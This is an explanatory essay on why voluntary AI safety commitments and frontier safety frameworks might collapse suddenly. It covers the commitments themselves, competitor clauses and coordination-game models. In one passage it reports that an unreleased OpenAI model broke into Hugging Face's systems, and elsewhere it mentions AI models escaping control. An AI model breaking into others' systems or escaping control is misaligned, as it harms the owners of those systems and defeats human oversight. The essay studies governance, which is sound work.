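# Modelling the sudden collapse of voluntary safety commitments among AI developers

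## What AI developers have promised, and what would count as a sudden collapse

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release and to guard them against theft. Some have also said they would stop work on a model they could not make safe. These commitments are voluntary, meaning that no law requires developers to make or keep them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and treats voluntary commitments as the one actually in use for the most capable systems, and also as the weakest in design. Any firm can leave, and one firm's departure can change what the promise is worth to the others. The commitments might therefore collapse suddenly after seeming to hold for years.

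### The promises

The White House secured the first large set of voluntary commitments in July 2023, from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an archive copy of the accompanying fact sheet, lists eight promises. The companies would test their systems before release, partly through outside experts, and share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They would protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief would need to run the model) and let outsiders report flaws. They would also develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish what their systems can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

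Eight more companies signed that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) presented the promises as a "bridge to government action", and the companies meant them to last until regulation covered the same issues. There was no penalty for breaking them, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up monitoring either. They scored the companies on public evidence, and the average was 53 per cent. They also note that the July version covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company behind the leaders could read it as requiring little. The September version set the threshold at each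 company's own best model.

The second set came out of a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names sixteen signers, nine of which had also signed at the White House. The newcomers included Zhipu from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, and xAI. Four more companies joined later. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments go further than the White House list. Each signer agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and to publish all this before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risk below the threshold. Under the full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,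 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they publish the changes and their reasons.

Each Seoul signer promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards it will apply when its models reach given levels of dangerous capability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September under the name Responsible Scaling Policy. Usually, the company picks a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must not go further until it has tighter security for the model's weights and stronger controls on its use.

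The frameworks differ most on that last step. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found twelve published frameworks in December 2025. Nine had conditions for halting a model's release and eight had conditions for halting its development. According to METR's table, only six had both, although the Seoul promise covers both. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signers with no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management that organisations now use, but notes how much they vary in scope, thresholds and enforceability.

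Some of these commitments are no longer fully voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than a set amount of computation) to publish a framework and comply with it. But each developer still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it can also make significant changes to them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. These firms now take a legal risk if they ignore their current framework, but they can still lawfully rewrite it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the documents sometimes lacked numerical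 thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Why a firm promises, and what the promise costs

Ajit Pai, of the US Federal Communications Commission, said that companies generally design commitments to serve their own interest, and that a commitment made under a regulator's threat is hardly voluntary, in remarks Eggerton reported in *Pai: Beware Voluntary Commitments*. Outsiders first suspect that companies make such commitments to head off regulation. European carmakers made their climate promises of the late 1990s under threat of regulation. Officials kept the right to propose a law if the carmakers fell short, and until then, Cordes reported, the only penalty was damage to the industry's public image.

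A firm that intends to spend money on safety may instead want a law, because a law would make its rivals spend too. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, welcomed the Seoul commitments, saying they would help prepare for domestic regulation.

Developers also have their own reasons for making commitments. Anthropic has said it wanted its policy to work as an "internal forcing function" in a large and growing organisation, by making safeguards a condition of launching a model. It also hoped other companies would copy the policy, in what it called a race to the top. Researchers who care about safety may prefer an employer that has put its intentions in writing. Business customers want assurance too, and Cohere, which sells mainly to them, wrote its framework around risks to its enterprise users.

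A promise that firms made mainly to forestall a law loses much of its point for all of them at once when the threat of law recedes, but a promise that a firm made mainly to discipline itself still serves its purpose.

However, keeping safety commitments has considerable direct costs. Anthropic (2026) records that it planned safeguards for its more dangerous models, including software to screen requests and answers as they pass, a second layer of monitoring afterwards, and a team to respond when someone gets round both. To protect the model weights, it planned to require several people's approval for access, plant decoy files that would expose an intruder, and sweep its offices for listening devices. Testing also takes time, which matters in an industry where a model can lose its lead in months.

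A developer loses the most from the halt, and how much it loses depends on whether other firms halt too. If every developer waits until its safeguards are ready, each loses some months of revenue. A developer that waits alone also loses customers, its position among the leading firms, and perhaps investors. Anthropic gave this disadvantage as its main reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

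A halt clause, however, barely constrains a developer until a model comes near the threshold. A developer that promised in 2023 to hold back a model with abilities no model then had could keep its promise without effort. Years of such compliance are weak evidence of what the firm will do once the clause begins to constrain it.

### Collapse, erosion, and what exactly has changed

A collapse is the loss of most of a group's compliance within a time that is short compared with how long the commitment had held. Suppose ten developers have kept a promise for three years, and seven of them drop it within six weeks, or about 4 per cent of that time. There is no natural cutoff for "short", but few people would dispute this case. Erosion is a gradual weakening through many small changes, and it can have the same result. For example, all ten developers might stay in the commitment but shorten their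 tests a little at every revision until the tests catch nothing.

Defection means abandoning or breaking a commitment that others still keep. A shock is a sudden outside event, or a first defection, that changes the payoffs or expectations of several developers at once. The repeal of a law or a rival's unexpected leap in capability could be a shock.

Whether a collapse has happened also depends on which companies one counts. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, but only a handful build models at the frontier. If four of those abandoned the promise to halt and every other signer kept it, 80 per cent of signers would still be complying, but most of the protection would be gone.

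A harder problem is that "compliance" can refer to a policy's text or a firm's conduct. Firms also react to their expectations about each other, and all three can change independently. For example, a hypothetical developer, Alder, might promise outside testers sixty days with every model before release, then delete the number from its policy because its lawyers worry about liability if a test runs short. It might still give testers sixty days because its hospital customers insist. A rival, Birch, might leave the same promise on its website but, under pressure to launch, give testers nine days and an unfinished version of the model. Anyone who compared only the two policies would wrongly conclude that Alder, rather than Birch, had defected.

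A third developer, Cedar, reads Alder's new policy, concludes that Alder is about to cut its testing, and starts planning a shorter schedule of its own. Neither developer has yet tested any model for less than sixty days, but the change in Cedar's expectations may be enough to bring about the cut in testing that Cedar feared.

Outsiders can follow the text of commitments more easily than companies' conduct. Anthropic posts its revisions, usually with the changes marked, and issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Most of the revisions were minor, so the number of changes is a poor measure of weakening. Conduct is harder to assess from public information. Wang and colleagues gave eleven of sixteen companies a zero for protecting model weights, but a zero meant only that they had found no public evidence of protection, and companies have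 some reason to keep their security arrangements private.

Developers sometimes change their written commitments to fit what they have already done. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, and its new policy extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. The lapse was tiny and the explanation was reasonable. If commitments were eroding, outsiders would see the same sequence with larger lapses and worse explanations.

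Expectations leave the least evidence, and they can be wrong from the start. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not hold to similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have taken the policy for something more binding. When those readers learn what the policy actually says, their expectations can change abruptly, even though the company has used a freedom it always had.

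### Payoffs, equilibrium and the order of exits

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has useful terms for describing this. A payoff is everything a party gains or loses from an outcome, as that party values it. A developer's payoff would include revenue, reputation, staff loyalty, legal risk and, if its leaders care about it, danger to the public. A best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

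Alder and Birch both start out testing for sixty days. As long as Birch tests, Alder gives up little by doing the same and would damage its reputation by stopping, so testing is its best response. If the same holds for Birch, both firms testing is an equilibrium, and it can last for years without enforcement. Both firms rushing may also be an equilibrium, because once Birch releases early, Alder's sixty days of testing give Birch two months of sales. Both firms might prefer testing, but neither could restore that equilibrium by acting alone, so an equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. An equilibrium lasts only as long as the payoffs that support it. It also depends on what the firms believe about each other, because they often have to act before they can see what a rival has done.

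Suppose Alder and Birch both abandon testing in the same month. They may have left because of a common cause, an outside event that makes several parties leave without reacting to one another. For example, a government might repeal the law that both firms had hoped to forestall. Alternatively, Alder may have left for its own reasons and Birch may have left because Alder did. The dates could be identical in both cases, but they differ in whether Birch would have stayed if Alder had. Persuading Alder to stay would therefore have kept Birch only in the second case.

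Dates alone can mislead about why companies adopt safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. Nearly all of that growth came at the start of the year, around the Seoul signers' deadline. METR's March 2025 edition already listed twelve companies, the same number it would list in December. Some companies may well have been imitating Anthropic, as Anthropic had hoped, but the shared deadline is enough to explain the timing. Companies could also drop their commitments at around the same time for similarly ordinary reasons.

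Still, a common cause has to be large to move many firms at once, because developers differ in their finances, customers and convictions, and reach their capability thresholds at different times. If each firm considered only its own circumstances, departures would probably be spread over years, with a few firms leaving early and a few never leaving. That leaves unexplained why a commitment that held for years would fail within weeks.

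## How one developer's safety policy depends on its rivals

Developers' safety frameworks may be part of the explanation. Several include a competitor clause, which lets the developer lower its safeguards, or obliges it to raise them, in response to what rivals do. When one firm lowers its safeguards, the clauses that allow reductions permit other firms to do the same.

Most of the clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline. A firm might ask how much more its new model would help someone make a weapon than a search engine would, or than the models of 2023 would. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI paper by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), calls this approach sensible in general, partly because marginal risk is easier to measure than total risk, but raises concerns about using a competitor's model as the baseline. Of the thirteen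 organisations with a framework in October 2025, at least six used that baseline explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

### The clauses as rules

Each clause has a condition that the firm must observe and an action that follows. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon describe their frameworks as of October 2025.

| Developer and period | What the firm must observe | What it may or must then do | Direction of safeguards |
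|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023–2024 | A reckless "bad actor" is about to cause a global catastrophe, and AI would help to stop it | May loosen its restrictions, in consultation with governments | Down |
| Anthropic, October 2024 – February 2026 | A rival passes, or will soon pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this poses a serious risk to the world | May lower its required safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Down |
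| Anthropic since February 2026, if it leads | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no rival soon will | Must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead ends | Up |
| Anthropic since February 2026, if rivals are careful | Strong evidence shows that all rivals with such models, now or soon, can make that argument | Must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary | Up |
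| Anthropic since February 2026, if a rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows a significant improvement that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | Up |
| OpenAI since April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May adjust its own safeguards, under four conditions | Down |
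| Google DeepMind, February – September 2025 | Other organisations have not adopted similar protocols | May hold back from adopting its own | Down |
| Google DeepMind since September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security | May adjust its security level | Down |
| Meta since February 2025 | A catastrophe could happen without its particular model | Does not class the model as critical | Down |
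| Microsoft since February 2025 | Its model adds little to available tools, including downloadable models | May rate the model as less dangerous | Down |
| Amazon since February 2025 | Its model adds little to public research and existing tools, perhaps including other models | May rate the model as less dangerous | Down |

Anthropic's clause widened greatly in its first year. The 2023 exception covered only an "extreme emergency", but from October 2024 ordinary competition could be enough, and the clause no longer required Anthropic to consult a government first. The summary at the front of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and it omitted the exception.

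Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the company's promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever rivals did. Anthropic therefore no longer needed an exception to that promise, and the policy's new clauses about competitors add obligations instead. These clauses apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could double the pace of AI progress.

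But these obligations can lapse quickly. When Anthropic leads, it must delay only while it believes its lead is significant. It must match careful rivals only if all the relevant rivals are careful, so a single careless one ends that obligation. In a close race against one careless firm, neither obligation to delay applies. A rival's defection can therefore free Anthropic to weaken its own safeguards, even under a clause that otherwise raises them, because the clause's condition is no longer met.

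Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and it writes in the July version that it "would strongly consider" doing so. If it goes ahead largely because rivals would impose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also set out what it knows about rivals' models and safeguards.

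The definition of "highly capable" already matters. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met the underlying threshold. Anthropic based that statement on its expectations "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Whether its policy now obliges it to delay anything depends largely on its evidence about rivals.

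OpenAI had no competitor clause in its first framework, from 2023. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. For a model with "Critical" capability, which could open up new routes to severe harm, it requires such safeguards during development too. It may relax these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists four conditions. OpenAI must:

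- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment
- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Anthropic's 2024 clause had nothing like the last condition. In principle, Anthropic could have gone below the rival it was reacting to.

In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* adds that OpenAI had tightened its safeguards. In September, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework, according to its *Path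 to Astra*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that the company was still drafting rules for training at the end of that month. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement framework by early December, so the 2025 clause is probably still in force.

Google DeepMind came closest to making its whole framework conditional on what its rivals did. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. If every firm had written the same sentence, each could have waited for the others to start. DeepMind removed the sentence that September but kept a narrower provision on security and a remark that its security recommendations would be of limited use unless the whole field followed them.

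Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide how dangerous a model is. Meta treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Under this test, once a rival had released a model with the same ability, Meta's own would arguably not count as critical, however dangerous it was. The requirement for stronger safeguards would never arise, so Meta would not need to lower any, and outsiders might see no change. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

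### What a firm must judge before it lowers its safeguards

To use a downward clause properly, a firm has to judge whether the rival's model is really as capable, whether its safeguards are really weaker, and whether matching them would leave total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues point out that the frameworks do not explain how the companies would make any of these judgements.

Developers find it hard to judge how capable even their own models are. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, although it had not established that the model needed them. Anthropic later explained that its models were passing most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The tests did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the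 trials finished. METR had access to extensive internal data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disagreed with the company about whether the models of July 2026 might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

A rival has much less information. It can read a competitor's announcements, but these may exaggerate or rely on tests that are hard to compare. Anthropic also withheld much of the evidence behind METR's wider assessment of its research. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said this was partly to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster. That's a reasonable safety concern, but withholding the evidence leaves competitors to guess at Anthropic's capabilities. If they overestimate them, they may conclude that a dangerous capability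 is already widely available and that their own restraint achieves little.

Safeguards are also hard to see from outside. Companies keep some of them confidential, and testing a finished model may not reveal what its developer did before release. Two firms may also achieve the same protection by different methods. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI described its recent training pause as a costly safety decision made without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. If OpenAI doesn't know this, it would struggle to meet its own requirement of rigorous confirmation.

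The effect on total risk depends on the kind of harm. If a terrorist already has access to a model that will help make a biological weapon, a second such model may add little, which is the companies' best case. But the terrorist may not know about the first model, may find it harder to use, or may get further by combining the two. For accidents, such as dangerous medical advice, harm grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model, so a second one adds harm even if it is no less safe than the first. A second model also adds to the risk of losing control. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent, nearly double. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

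Errors in these judgements won't necessarily cancel out. Overestimating a rival's model and underestimating its safeguards both make it seem more justified for a firm to lower its own safeguards, and a firm that is losing customers has a motive to make both mistakes. Even if a firm weakens its safeguards for mistaken reasons, other firms can then correctly observe that they are weaker and invoke their own clauses.

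### Sudden and slow decline

Williams and colleagues argue that the clauses could erode safety standards even if companies made all these judgements perfectly. They describe a "race to the bottom" in which the least responsible developer sets the baseline for everyone. When it defects, the others fear a competitive disadvantage and quickly lower their safeguards too. This could be a collapse in the sense used here.

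Their "boiling frog" scenario is a case of erosion, in which each firm accepts increases in risk that look small on their own and nobody tracks the total. If six firms each make three decisions, and each decision raises the industry's total risk by 5 per cent, the total rises to 1.05¹⁸, or about 2.4 times its starting level, although no single decision raised it by more than 5 per cent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had already warned of "risk creep" from companies' use of marginal risk.

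Williams and colleagues consider both scenarios plausible if no regulator or other body monitors total risk, but they do not estimate how likely either is. The same clause could lead to either scenario. The sudden one is more likely when several firms notice a large gap at once, and the slow one when there is a series of small gaps.

### The case for the clauses, and the reply

The companies make a serious argument that if an equally capable but badly protected model is already available, a firm that keeps strict safeguards bears all their disadvantages while attackers use the other model. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It wrote in February 2026 that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

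Anthropic adds that some of the highest safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. It cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". A company that promised unconditionally to reach that level might be unable to keep its promise, which is one reason to state the exception in advance.

Critics reply that the exception weakens the promise long before anyone uses it. When OpenAI introduced its clause, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said it signalled that none of OpenAI's safety statements were "carved in stone". Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Marcus also said that competitive pressure, not safety, governed OpenAI's decisions. That claim goes further than the clause,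 which limits when and how far OpenAI may retreat, though OpenAI itself decides whether it has met those limits. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

A firm may also have reasons not to use its permission. If it recognises a danger, guards against it and later removes the safeguard, it will struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that its own contribution made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold them all liable. A firm that removed a safeguard could also lose public trust. OpenAI's clause permits weaker safeguards, but *Managing frontier AI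 risk* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company recently paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### A chain of three firms

A small example shows how a false belief could spread. Three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have equally capable models, each protected by safeguards that rate 8 out of 10. Each firm's policy has the same clause, which lets it lower its safeguards to a rival's level if the rival has an equally capable model with weaker protection.

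1. Cedar releases a new version of its model. Its safeguards are still at 8, but it keeps its best filter confidential, so they look like a 5 from outside.
2. Birch, which is losing customers to Cedar, concludes that Cedar has dropped to 5 and lowers its own safeguards to 5.
3. Alder isn't sure about Cedar and ignores it. But it can see that Birch really has dropped to 5, so it does the same.

One release has led to two reductions, although no firm had weakened anything when the chain began. Birch acted on a false belief about Cedar, and Alder then responded to a correct reading of its rival. Cedar is now the only firm at 8 and has two rivals at 5, so its own clause allows it to drop as well, which would make Birch's belief come true.

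If all three firms had to meet OpenAI's conditions, the requirement to acknowledge a reduction publicly would not stop the chain. It might speed it up, because Alder would learn of Birch's reduction sooner. The requirement to remain more protective than the rival would limit how far protection fell. If protection were scored in whole points, Birch could go no lower than 6, and Alder, comparing itself with Birch, no lower than 7. But if a tiny margin counted as more protective, Birch could fall to 5.1 and Alder to 5.2. The limit on total risk might not help, since Birch would assess it on the false assumption that a model protected at only 5 was already available.

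Rigorous confirmation would stop the chain at its first link. Cedar had not dropped to 5, so Birch could not confirm that it had. Birch would have to stay at 8, and Alder would have nothing to react to. If Cedar really had released its model at 5, Birch might be able to confirm it and go ahead. The chain would then stop only if Birch applied the limit on total risk strictly, counting both the additional people exposed to a weakly protected model and the chance that Alder would follow.

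## Coordination games: promises worth keeping only if others keep them

Whether a promise is stable to begin with depends on what a developer would gain by dropping it while its rivals still keep theirs.

### Two games that differ by one number

Suppose Alder and Birch must each decide whether to keep a promise to test for sixty days, and neither can see what the other has decided. The table gives Alder's payoffs in two possible games. Birch's payoffs are the mirror image.

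| Alder | Birch | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps | Keeps | 10 | 10 |
| Keeps | Drops | 0 | 0 |
| Drops | Keeps | 12 | 4 |
| Drops | Drops | 4 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder does better by dropping the promise whatever Birch does. It gets 12 instead of 10 if Birch keeps the promise, and 4 instead of 0 if Birch drops it. The same is true for Birch, so the only equilibrium is for both to drop the promise and get 4, although both would get 10 by keeping it. If the firms play a single round, no voluntary commitment is stable, so none could last for years and then collapse. The firms would need some other reason to keep the promise, such as fear of later retaliation.

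In the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt or trust dilemma, a firm that drops the promise while the other keeps it gets 4 instead of 12, and the other payoffs stay the same. Alder's best response is then to keep if Birch keeps and to drop if Birch drops, so there are two equilibria. The same firms with the same preferences can all keep the promise or all abandon it. Alder earns 10 from keeping if Birch also keeps and nothing if Birch drops, but it earns 4 from dropping either way, so it keeps if it thinks Birch is more than 40 per cent likely to keep. If Alder's estimate fell from 90 per cent to 30, Alder would drop the promise, even though testing cost no more than before.

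Both firms prefer the equilibrium in which they keep their commitments, but it is also the riskier one. In a symmetric game like this one, game theorists call a choice risk-dominant if it has the higher expected payoff for a firm that thinks its rival is equally likely to keep or drop. Here keeping is worth 5 on average and dropping is worth 4, so keeping is risk-dominant. If dropping were worth 6, both firms would still prefer to keep together, but dropping would be risk-dominant.

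### Which game the developers are in

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' situation as the first game, the prisoner's dilemma. It reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which says that competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down alone. But a firm that slows alone gets 0 in both games, so the petition's claim fits either one. The games differ in what a developer would do if it were confident that its rivals were holding back.

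Anthropic has given evidence for both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma. In June 2026, its *When AI builds itself* said the company expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so, which is the preference of a firm in an assurance game. The same essay calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because a developer that continued while others paused could take the lead, which corresponds to the payoff of 12 in the prisoner's dilemma. The two statements are compatible if the payoff from leaving depends on whether rivals would notice. Verification might then reassure firms about each other and also remove the gain from secret defection, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

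That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace and promised to give outside evaluators desks, laptops and broad access inside the company. He said that further steps would need coordination across the industry, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same access the same day, and The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption. Firms in an assurance game would be expected to match each other's promises in this way. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so the episode is weak evidence of what either firm would do when the sacrifice was large.

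*Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent giving a different reason for not slowing down: "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A player in either game could make this prediction about a rival. The best evidence of which game developers are playing would be a developer's internal estimate of what it would gain by abandoning a commitment first, or its choice when it knew that rivals were waiting and could not see what it did.

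The equilibrium also depends on how dangerous the firms think racing is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. If the better of their two AI models gets ahead of safety research, the firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. At low risk, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing (keeping level with safety research) are both equilibria, as in an assurance game. At high risk, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing no longer is.

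In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with intermediate risk, a firm that briefly slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to sustain the race, even though both firms would prefer to pace together. They also find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress until they release a model, because a defector can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

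A firm that sees little danger may not face a dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player earns 2 per round if both develop unsafely and only 1 if both develop safely. Two safe players do better overall than two unsafe ones only if the risk accumulated through unsafe play over the race can exceed about 13 per cent. Assurances about rivals would not persuade a firm to develop safely if it believed the risk was lower.

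According to *Against racing to AGI* and *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), governments that took the risks of war and loss of control seriously would be in an assurance game, because they would prefer mutual restraint to racing. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

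### The example for many firms

The assurance game extends easily to more firms. Let n be the share of the other developers that keep a promise, and c the cost of keeping it. Keeping the promise rather than dropping it is then worth

10n − c.

A firm gains 10 from keeping its commitment if all the others keep theirs, and proportionally less as others abandon theirs. The two-firm game above is the case where c is 4.

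Whatever the others do, a firm keeps the promise if c is below 0, perhaps because customers pay extra for tested models, and drops it if c is above 10. If c is between 0 and 10, all firms keeping the promise and all firms dropping it are both equilibria. When c is 4, each firm keeps the promise if it expects more than 40 per cent of the others to do so. When c is 8, the threshold is 80 per cent.

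This explains how a commitment could collapse, but not when. Whether the cost c is 2 or 9, the firms might all stay or all leave, and the model doesn't predict which. This is partly because it assumes, unrealistically, that every firm knows c exactly and knows that all the others know it too.

### A little private uncertainty

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, dropped that assumption. In a global game, each player sees the true conditions with a small error of its own. They showed that in two-player, two-choice games, the players must choose the risk-dominant option as the errors shrink towards zero. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, extended the argument to large groups. The example used here is their main example in different units.

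Suppose each developer privately estimates c with an error whose standard deviation is 0.1, so that about two thirds of estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. A developer whose estimate is above 10 will drop the promise whatever the others do. A developer whose estimate is exactly 10 expects about half of the others to have higher estimates and drop theirs. Even if all the rest keep their promises, keeping is worth only 5 − 10 = −5 to this developer, so it drops too.

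The same is true of firms slightly below 10. With errors of this size, any firm with an estimate above about 9.7 should drop the promise, even if every firm below 10 keeps it. But the other firms can work this out, so anyone near 9.7 now expects about half of its rivals to leave. That lowers the cutoff to about 9.5, and repeating the argument lowers it further. The same reasoning works upwards from 0. Firms there keep the promise regardless, which encourages those slightly above 0 to keep it too, and this second cutoff rises until it meets the first at 5.

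If one of five developers has an estimate of c exactly at the switching point, it knows c almost perfectly but not whether its estimate is the lowest of the five, the highest or somewhere in between. Each position is equally likely, so the share of the other four that will keep their promises is equally likely to be 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. The average share is ½, which gives keeping the promise an expected value of 5 − c. The firm is indifferent only when c is 5, so that is the switching point.

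Morris and Shin show that the cutoff is the same for any number of firms. Executives wouldn't have to work through all the rounds of reasoning, because a firm that treated every value of n as equally likely and chose the action with the highest expected payoff would make the same decision.

Suppose the cost rises by 8 per cent, from 4.8 to 5.2, perhaps because customers have become less patient. The share of firms that have an estimate above 5, and so drop the promise, rises from about 2 per cent to about 98 per cent. Even at 5.2, each firm would be 4.8 better off keeping the promise if all the others kept it. An earlier rise from 1 to 4.8 would have had almost no effect on compliance, so outsiders would have seen no warning.

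The change is this abrupt only if the firms' estimates are close together. If the errors in those estimates had a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would raise the share of firms that drop the commitment from about 42 per cent to 58. Firms' choices in the model also don't depend on their past choices, so nearly all of them would return if the cost fell back to 4.8. That seems optimistic for firms that have already dismissed their testers.

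### Shocks to payoffs and shocks to beliefs

A shock to payoffs changes c, or the 10 that firms gain when they all keep their promises. If a rival's new model wins customers every week, a firm loses more by spending sixty days on testing than it used to. A shock to beliefs changes what firms expect of each other without changing either number.

When the cost c is 4, a developer that expects 90 per cent of the others to keep their commitments values keeping its own at 5. If its expectation falls to 30 per cent, the value falls to −1 and it leaves. If its expectation stayed at 90 per cent, c would have to rise from 4 to 10 to produce the same −1. A false rumour about rivals' plans could therefore do as much damage as an increase of that size in the cost of testing.

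The remedy depends on the kind of shock. Evidence that rivals are still testing would counter a shock to beliefs, but would do little for a developer whose costs had risen to 11. In practice one event can be both kinds of shock, as when a rival's early release takes customers from Alder and also reveals something about the rival's intentions.

### Why public news has more effect

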